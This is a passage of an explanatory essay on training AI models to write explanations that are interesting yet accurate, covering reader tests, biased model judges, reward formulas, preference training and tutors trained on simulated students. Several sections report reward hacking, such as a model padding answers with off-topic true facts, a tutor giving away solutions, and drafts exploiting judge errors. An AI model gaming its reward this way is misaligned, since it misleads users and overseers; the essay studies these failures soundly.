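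The false-belief question is the most useful for judging a lively explanation and the easiest to word badly. "Did walking improve memory?" suggests that the trial measured memory. It is better to ask about several outcomes, such as memory, mood and blood pressure, and to offer "the trial didn't measure this" as an answer for each. If readers of one version of the explanation choose "improved" for memory much more often than readers of another, the first version has probably misled them.

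The test question should target the mistake readers are most likely to make. *Causal theory error in college students' understanding of science studies* describes a general tendency to see a cause behind events that occur together. For example, if a study found only that people who walk in the evening sleep better, readers might conclude that walking was the reason, even if the explanation didn't include that claim. The test should then ask whether the study shows that taking up evening walks would improve someone's sleep.

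### What readers want to read

Interest is easiest to measure with ratings. In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) used ratings to measure both interest and caution. Participants read nine short news stories, some of which ended with a caveat. One group of 83 people rated how confident the researchers seemed, and another group of 81 rated how interesting the stories were. Separate groups prevented answers to one question from affecting answers to the other.

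A caveat that gave a specific reason for caution lowered the researchers' perceived confidence by 19 points out of 100 (d = 1.18). Interest changed by less than half a point, and the data are compatible with a true change of up to about 4 points in either direction. The result suggests that an explanation can be accurate with very little loss of interest.

But readers can notice caution without learning what to be cautious about. In a second experiment, Bott and colleagues used nonsense caveats, which began with a warning phrase such as "One caveat to the findings" and continued with something irrelevant, such as a fact about brain activity in a story about testosterone and empathy. These caveats lowered perceived confidence by 6 points, even though they gave readers no actual limitation.

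Ratings are also a weak guide to what people would do. Everyone in these experiments went through each story to the end, and the caveats came last, so they could not make anyone stop partway. In a fourth experiment, journalism students in a mock newsroom chose which press releases to publish, and caveats made no difference to their judgements. *Claims of causality in health news* reports a randomised trial that tested, outside the laboratory, the common assumption that cautious claims have no place in a competitive news market.

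Researchers can estimate interest in a chatbot's explanation by showing participants the first paragraph and letting them read on, switch to something else or stop, for the same pay. They can then compare how many people keep reading each version. But a writer can raise this number by withholding the result until the end, and paid participants may stop sooner than someone who wanted to know the answer.

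Usage logs record what real users do, in far larger numbers, but they are the hardest to interpret because long reading times and follow-up questions can come from fascination or confusion. A sensible study would use continuation as its main measure of interest and ratings to help explain it. It should also include a few deliberately dull explanations, because a measure that can't distinguish them from the others won't detect subtler differences.

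### Explanations that model judges liked

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use a model as the judge instead. Model judges can predict people's opinions fairly well. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a judge's scores for the quality of analogies correlated at 0.66 with the average ratings of 15 people.

AI judges also share some human biases. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), longer explanations got higher ratings from both models (a correlation of 0.51) and people (0.46). The models disagreed with one another much less than people did, which could make a shared bias look like a reliable result. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), which covers explanations of software failures, AI judges passed about 90% of explanations for brevity, while people passed 58%.

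*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations that judges rated highly would help people learn. The lesson covered how to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative test. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four earns full marks, and one that splits them seven and one earns about half.

Three AI models acting as judges preferred explanations written by several models working in sequence to those written by a single model. Experts picked the final explanations from the top-rated quarter. On one of the three teaching tasks, they had to reject other highly rated explanations for ignoring the structure of the circuit, an omission the researchers call a critical error.

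The trial's analysis covered 144 people, who all practised with feedback. Forty had no explanation, 62 read the models' explanations, and 42 read short ones by experts. They then solved new circuit problems and two other kinds of problem with the same logic, which were finding a blockage in a water system and a number in an ordered list. The groups didn't differ significantly on any of the three, so the highly rated explanations gave no detectable advantage over practice alone, but with groups this small the trial could easily have missed a benefit of less than half a standard deviation.

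The experts' explanations did seem to help people who had started well. Among the 56 such people across the three groups, those who read the experts' explanations beat those with no explanation on the circuit problems by d = 1.08. That result comes from an exploratory search through subgroups, where large effects often appear by chance. Ai and colleagues suggest that the models' explanations were too long and complex for the task, and that the judges' criteria, which included depth and level of detail, didn't penalise this.

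A model judge whose ratings of individual claims match experts' ratings can do much of the checking, but researchers still need to test what people learned.

### An experiment to measure the trade-off

Training two copies of a model, one on readers' favourite drafts and one on random drafts, as proposed earlier, would show how readers' preferences change what a model writes. With three more versions, researchers could measure the whole trade-off.

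They would choose 60 recent studies, some of them randomised trials and others that found only associations. For each one, they would produce five explanations of about the same length:

- A plain explanation by the original model.
- A lively explanation by the same model.
- The same lively explanation after an expert has corrected only its errors.
- An explanation by the copy trained on random drafts.
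- An explanation by the copy trained on readers' favourites.

Experts who didn't know which version was which would score support and coverage and record any serious error of scope, certainty or cause. With 10 claims in each explanation, they would check 3,000 claims. At six minutes each, that would take 300 hours, or 600 if two experts checked every claim. A model judge could do part of this work if the researchers first compared its judgments with the experts' on a sample.

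Each layperson would see only one version of any given study. One group would rate how interesting the versions were. A second would read everything and take the tests immediately and again a week later. A third could stop reading at any point and would then take the same tests, which would show how much each version taught everyone who started it, including those who didn't finish.

The main result would be a plot with interest on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, and one point for each version. These figures are invented:

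| Version | Readers who finish | Explanations with no serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40% | 90% |
| Lively | 60% | 70% |
| Lively, then corrected | 58% | 92% |
| Trained on random drafts | 45% | 84% |
| Trained on favourites | 70% | 56% |

The lively version is to the right of the plain one and below it on the chart, scoring 20 points higher on interest and 20 lower on accuracy. The corrected version is almost directly above the lively one, which means it is more accurate and about as interesting, so in this example the errors did very little to hold readers' attention. It also beats the plain version on both measures. Training on favourites instead of random drafts raises interest by 25 points and lowers accuracy by 28. The choice between the corrected version and the one trained on favourites would depend on the test results, especially how many readers came away with a false belief.

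With 60 explanations per version, each accuracy figure would have a margin of error of roughly 7 to 13 percentage points. The plot should show these margins, and detecting smaller differences would require more studies. Researchers should connect the points for the five explanations of each study. Otherwise the topics could create a false pattern, since studies of dinosaurs may be both more interesting than studies of insomnia and easier to explain correctly.

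## How can a model be trained to be interesting and accurate?

A developer can plot interest against accuracy to see how versions of an explanation compare on each, but training needs a single reward. Someone has to decide how to combine the two in that reward, and the choice can determine which explanation the model learns to write.

### A weighted sum or a floor

Let A be an explanation's accuracy and E its interest, each scored from 0 to 1. The weighted sum described earlier, with interest in place of approval, becomes

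reward = wA + (1 − w)E

where w is the weight on accuracy. The developer could instead set a floor and reward the most interesting explanation whose accuracy is at least that high.

Suppose a model can write three explanations of the walking trial, with these invented scores:

| | Accuracy | Interest | Sum with w = 0.5 | Sum with w = 0.7 | Meets a floor of 0.90? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.675 | 0.785 | Yes |
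| Careful story | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.760 | 0.824 | Yes |
| Hyped story | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.825 | 0.775 | No |

Equal weights choose the hyped story. A weight of 0.7 chooses the careful story, and so does the floor, because the careful story is the more interesting of the two that meet it. The weighted sum switches from hype to care where the two stories tie:

0.92w + 0.60(1 − w) = 0.70w + 0.95(1 − w), so w = 0.35/0.57 ≈ 0.61

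When w is above about 0.87, the plain version scores highest. A weight that works for these three explanations may fail for others. If the hyped story's accuracy were 0.80, for example, it would score highest even with w = 0.7, while the floor would still exclude it. But the floor gives no credit for accuracy above 0.90, so a model would lower its accuracy from 0.99 to 0.90 for a tiny gain in interest.

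A developer can enforce the floor with a penalty:

reward = E − k × (shortfall below the floor)

The hyped story is 0.35 more interesting than the careful one but falls short on accuracy by 0.20. If k, the weight on that shortfall, is 1, the hyped story still scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.60. The careful story scores higher only when k exceeds 0.35/0.20 = 1.75. A training program can raise k automatically for as long as the model keeps falling short.

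The developer must also decide whether the floor applies to every explanation or only to the average. A floor of 0.90 on the average would let the model write one hyped explanation for every ten careful ones.

All of these rules depend on the accuracy score. If a model judge mistakenly gives the hyped story 0.90 for accuracy, its weighted sums rise to 0.925 and 0.915 and it meets the floor, so it wins under all three rules. Model judges make such mistakes, and training makes them matter more. A model that writes thousands of drafts will eventually write some that the judge overrates, and it will be rewarded for them.

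### Google's text simplifier

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system designed to simplify difficult texts while losing as little information as possible. The system is built on a weighted sum, with readability in place of interest. The researchers used a score much like a training reward to search for a better prompt, and did not fine-tune a model.

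One Gemini model simplified 123 short texts, and another rated the readability of each result from 1 to 10. A third split each original into single claims, looked for each claim in the simplified version and listed anything added. It then marked eight kinds of error, which the team weighted by how serious they judged each kind to be.

| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Added a false claim | 4 |
| Made a true claim false | 4 |
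| Changed a claim significantly | 3 |
| Left out a whole claim | 2 |
| Lost a nuance or connotation | 2 |
| Lost a specific detail | 1 |
| Changed a claim slightly | 1 |
| Added something off topic | 1 |

The team scored each prompt by subtracting a tenth of its average error total from its average readability. Another Gemini model used the results to rewrite the prompt. The team stopped after 824 cycles because the scores had levelled off. They picked the final prompt by hand from the best ones and added four examples.

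This formula penalizes errors only lightly. A false claim lowers the score by 0.4 points, so two false claims matter less than one step on the readability scale. "An evening walk cures insomnia and sharpens your memory" might lose 4 points for the memory claim, 4 for the cure and perhaps 7 for everything it leaves out. After the division, the total penalty is 1.5 points, so the sentence would still beat a perfectly faithful version that the judge rated two steps harder to read.

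The simplified texts printed in the paper are far more faithful than that, but one contains a slip. The original calls a lung disease "increasingly recognized", which may mean only that doctors are identifying it more often. The simplified version says it is "becoming more common".

The team tested the final system in a randomised trial with 4,563 adults and 31 passages from six subject areas. They excluded people with a background in the subject they would read about. Participants saw the original text, the simplified text or both, and answered two five-option questions on each passage. Only some could look back at the text while answering.

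When readers could look back at the text, those with the simplified version answered 48.2% of questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for those with the original, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). The gain was much larger for biomedical papers, at 14.6 points (8.7 to 20.6), and ranged from 3.5 to 5.5 points for law, aerospace and computing, and finance. Readers who couldn't look back scored lower with either version, but the gain from simplification was still about 4 points.

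Those figures imply that readers of the simplified text did about 2 points worse on average in the two remaining subjects, biology news and literature. The drop could easily be chance, but their confidence in their answers rose significantly in both subjects. Guidroz and colleagues warn that confidence is a poor measure of comprehension.

The biggest gain on any question, 38 points, was for the passage about the lung disease. That question was about what happens to patients' lungs, so a reader could answer it correctly and still falsely believe that the disease is spreading. Guidroz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether distortion or chance explains why readers of the simplified text did worse on some questions. They also didn't ask whether either version was interesting, so the trial supports simplification as a way to improve comprehension but provides no evidence about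 livelier writing.

### Pairs that differ only in accuracy

A developer who wants to change the model itself can train it on pairs of texts, with one text in each pair marked as better. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises this quantity for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β × [change in log-probability of the better text − change in log-probability of the worse text])

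Both changes are relative to a frozen copy of the model, usually saved just before training starts. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move away from the copy. The loss shrinks as the better text becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

The formula has no term for accuracy, so the model learns whatever distinguishes the better texts from the worse ones. If the accurate text is usually the duller one, the model will learn to be dull. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem with length in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Removing false statements tends to shorten an answer, so DPO can teach a model to write much shorter answers. They therefore used only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10% and whose shares of supported claims differed by more than 10 percentage points.

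*TrueBrief* (2026) describes a way to make such pairs, in which the better text is a faithful summary and the worse one contains errors that a model has deliberately generated. For the walking trial, a developer could write one lively account and copy it with a single change, replacing "fell asleep about seven minutes sooner, on average" with "were cured". Both versions would include the opening about lying in the dark, so training on the pair would not teach the model to drop it.

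In a second set of pairs, both versions could state the same facts, with the livelier one marked as preferred. Neither paper tried this, but it would be a direct way to teach a model to be interesting without changing the findings.

Planted errors may be cruder than the ones models make on their own. A model that learns to avoid "cured" may still write "evening walks help people with insomnia" without mentioning the participants' age. If a developer instead uses an automatic accuracy score to label naturally written texts, the model may learn that score's mistakes. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) draws its preferences from several such scores. This should help when the scores make different mistakes, but not when they all miss the same error.

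### Rewards for supported claims

Chen and colleagues, most of them at Meta, also trained a model by scoring its answers as it wrote them. Their software searches the web for evidence to measure how well each answer is supported. The original version took about two minutes per answer, too slow for training, so they cut the time to under five seconds.

A model rewarded only for making supported claims can get a perfect score by making one safe claim. If detail is also rewarded, the model can pad its answer with correct facts that are off topic. In an early experiment, a model asked about a man named Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

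The final reward had three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

Here T is the number of claims, F is the number of supported claims, and λ and μ are weights. The first part rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. Across six sets of questions, the share of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points and the answers contained 23% more supported claims. A model judge preferred the new answers to the original model's more than half the time.

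These results show that a model can become more accurate without becoming terse or unhelpful, but they depend on the weights. Compare two invented answers, one with 10 claims that all have support and one with 50 claims of which 40 do. Their scores on the first two parts are

10/11 + λ log 11 and 40/51 + λ log 41

The longer answer scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.095, even though it contains ten unsupported claims. Similarly, the persuasive chatbots described earlier supplied more facts and got a larger share of them wrong.

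A developer could add interest to this reward as a fourth part. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes close to this. It combines rewards for factual accuracy with a reward for readable answers that people prefer and a penalty for length. The four-part reward and the paper's combined reward are both weighted sums, so enough appeal could in principle make up for a false claim.

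Web evidence is also a poor check on an explanation of a particular paper. Many web pages would support the claim that exercise is good for memory, even if the walking trial didn't find that.

### Tutors trained on simulated students

Another approach rewards a tutor model for what its student can do afterwards. Training takes far more conversations than real students could easily supply, so researchers use a second language model as the student.

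Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small Qwen model to tutor a Llama model in mathematics. After each conversation the student tried the same problem several times, with the conversation still in view. Model judges also decided whether the tutor had given away the solution or been unhelpful in other ways. The reward was

share of the student's attempts that were correct − λ, if any judge objected

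The table shows the effect of the penalty λ. In the last row, every judge had to approve a conversation, or it earned −1 however well the student did.

| Penalty | Gain in the student's success rate, in percentage points | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
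| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Floor | 12.6 | 5.3% |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to tell the student the answer. Larger penalties mostly reduced this, along with the student's success, though the uneven results between 0.75 and 1.25 suggest that chance differences between training runs also had an effect. The floor made the tutor about as strict as the largest penalty did, but less effective. When the tutor could also plan its replies in hidden text, the floor version's gain rose to 20.5 points.

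The judges looked for leaked solutions and unhelpful tutoring, so the reward did not directly measure whether the tutor's statements were true. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) did include accuracy, as one of six items on a teaching checklist. They scored possible replies with a weighted sum of GPT-4o's checklist rating and the predicted chance that the student would answer the next question correctly. They then trained a small Llama model on pairs of better and worse replies.

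The share of replies that GPT-4o judged accurate rose from 82% to 97%, but most of that gain came from an earlier step in which the model learned to imitate GPT-4o's replies. The predicted chance of a correct answer rose from 43% to 65%. Putting more weight on the student's success generally lowered the checklist rating. However, raising that weight from 0.75 to 1 did not increase predicted success further, and lowering it from 0.25 to 0 made even the checklist rating worse.

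The trained tutor raised the student's predicted success mainly by asking for smaller steps. In one conversation about the profit on chocolate-dipped strawberries, it asked, "how much is $50 divided by 2?" A smaller step may be what a stuck student needs, but a tutor can also earn this reward by asking questions that are too easy to teach anything.

In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) tried to close these loopholes by changing the test. Their simulated student has to solve a new problem of the same kind, and can see its own side of the conversation but not the tutor's. As in Wolfe and Mienko's experiment, the reward is based on how much of the possible improvement the student achieves, so going from 40% to 55% is a gain of 0.15/0.60 = 0.25. The tutor gets this reward only if a model judge finds that everything it said was correct and that it didn't give away the solution.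 Otherwise it gets a fixed penalty, which makes accuracy a minimum requirement in each conversation.

To see what each part contributed, they trained versions of a small tutor with one part missing. Another model judge rated the results.

| | Student's gain | Gave away the solution | Factual correctness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 4.19 |
| Without the two conditions | 0.23 | 61% | 3.43 |
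| Tested on the same problem, not a new one | 0.23 | 47% | 3.30 |

The simulated student learned almost as much from the tutors that made more mistakes. If this holds more widely, a reward for learning won't reliably keep a tutor accurate, so accuracy needs its own condition. The evidence is limited because each version was trained only once, and the drop in correctness in the last row is puzzling because that version kept both conditions.

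The conditions also didn't guarantee accuracy. In the same simulated conversations, the largest tutor's correctness rating fell from 4.77 to 4.56 after training, although it stayed about the same on real tutoring dialogues. Training also didn't improve what the reward didn't measure. Prompts for the student to justify an answer rose from 9% to 22% of the tutor's moves, but encouragement stayed at about 2%, and requests to work independently disappeared.

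### What simulated students leave out

Adak and colleagues say the most overlooked problem in this research is the need for a believable simulated student. A frozen Llama model playing the student doesn't get bored or leave the chat, so a tutor trained on it isn't rewarded for holding a student's attention. The human supervisors in the UK school trial spent much of their effort on pacing because real pupils lose patience.

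In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made simulated students more realistic by training them on real people's work. In chess, the simulated students predicted a particular player's next move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 in the same role. They then used a version trained on many players to train a chess tutor. The tutor earned a reward when its advice led the simulated player to a better move, and the reward shrank if the advice misdescribed the board or didn't follow the intended teaching style.

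Competitive chess players rated the advice without knowing which tutor had written it.

| | Free of misleading errors | Teaching quality, out of 5 | Fit to the student, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim and both checks | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

This is encouraging because accuracy, teaching quality and fit to the student all improved together, and people did the rating. With 74 ratings per tutor, the drop from 75.7% to 71.6% is three ratings and could be chance, while the rise from 75.7% to 90.5% is eleven. Yang and colleagues credit the trained simulator, but the tutor trained with it was also the only one whose reward checked for mistakes about the board. That check alone might explain much of the gain in accuracy. A tutor trained with a GPT-5.4 student and a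 separate check for errors would have been a fairer comparison.

The simulators may also be too easy to teach, because Yang and colleagues trained and scored them on reaching the correct answer after guidance, whether or not the real student would have reached it. *PEARL* (2026) proposes modelling a simulated student's understanding and decisions separately, which could in principle represent someone who follows an explanation but doesn't act on it.

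None of the tutors from these four studies has taught real students in a published trial. However, the article writer described earlier, which Soós and colleagues trained on simulated readers, helped real people answer more questions correctly. So the general method can work outside a simulation, at least for a single article.

### Models that write, read and edit

A developer can also divide the work among several models without training any of them on a reward. Jiang, Shi and Luo (2025), in *JRE-L*, built a loop of three small models to turn research papers into popular articles:

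1. The journalist writes an article from the paper.
2. The reader, a weaker model, reads the article and writes notes explaining its key terms.
3. The editor looks for mistakes and gaps in the notes and suggests changes to the article.
4. The journalist revises the article, and the cycle repeats.

Jiang and colleagues first asked a model directly how readable an article was, but the model's answers were unsatisfactory, probably because models and people find different things difficult. A weak reader shows where an article is unclear by misunderstanding it.

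Four people who had, or were studying for, master's degrees then rated articles on 20 papers. These are their average ratings, out of 5, for papers outside their own field.

| | Human-written summaries | GPT-4 | Three-model loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 2.75 | 3.40 | 3.65 |
| Information conveyed | 2.85 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Authenticity | 3.25 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Interest | 2.65 | 3.15 | 3.20 |

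The loop's articles were slightly easier and more interesting than GPT-4's, and slightly less informative and authentic. None of those differences was statistically significant, but a small loss of accuracy would be unsurprising because the editor sees the article and the reader's notes but never the paper. If the journalist wrongly writes that walking sharpens the memory and the reader notes this down correctly, the editor cannot detect the error. Giving the editor the paper, or adding a fact-checker that has it, would be a simple improvement.

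In *LLMs as Science Journalists*, Alshomary, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to interview researchers, who then wrote their own lay summaries. Another model created the training data by turning about 18,000 papers and their press releases into imaginary interviews. The team then trained the interviewing models further on preference pairs that favoured questions seeking clarification or asking about the research's impact on society.

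Nine doctoral students in computer science each used the trained interviewer for one of their papers and an ordinary Llama model for another. Seven preferred the interviewer for learning to communicate their work. Several said it made them think harder, whereas most of them spent their time giving instructions when they used the ordinary model.

An expert who writes the summary can leave out anything the research didn't find, which is an advantage over a model whose summary must be checked afterwards. But training on press releases may encourage exaggeration, because they often exaggerate and Alshomary and colleagues selected theirs for plain language, scientific context and social impact, not for agreement with the papers. Repeated questions about impact might also tempt a researcher to promise too much. Nobody checked the accuracy of the finished summaries, so the study can't show whether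 either problem occurred.

### Developers' rules and study modes

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution says its model Claude should not try to maximise engagement or reliance, and should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, by being worth returning to. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to flatter users, and say that the facts in an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases it.

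Both documents have honesty rules that apply to simplified explanations, though neither sets a numerical limit on how much an explanation may simplify. Under the Model Spec, deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding is a kind of lying. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude choose what to emphasise, but not deliberately create false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements. Both rules would allow a model to leave out that the walking trial had 400 participants, but not to hide the size of the benefit to make the result sound better.

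These rules work more like a minimum requirement than one factor to weigh against others, since a more enjoyable answer doesn't excuse a misleading one. Their weakness is their focus on deliberate deception. When a model changes "helped" to "helps" out of habit, the error isn't deliberate, so it falls under the documents' more general instructions to avoid mistakes and express the right amount of confidence. Those instructions are much harder to enforce because someone has to notice the error first.

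Study modes change how much of the work the learner does. ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI added in July 2025, asks guiding questions, breaks a topic into steps and checks what the user has understood. At launch it relied on special instructions to the existing model, which OpenAI warned could cause inconsistent behaviour and mistakes. Google and Anthropic released similar modes the same year. Google had also trained its LearnLM models on people's preferences between replies to make them follow teaching instructions more reliably, according to *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026).

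Guiding questions can reveal a learner's misunderstanding that a straight answer would miss, but they don't make a model's claims more accurate. They suit someone preparing for an exam better than someone with insomnia who wants to know whether an evening walk is worth trying. That person needs the seven-minute figure, the age of the participants and perhaps a reason to keep reading, all of which a good ordinary answer can provide.
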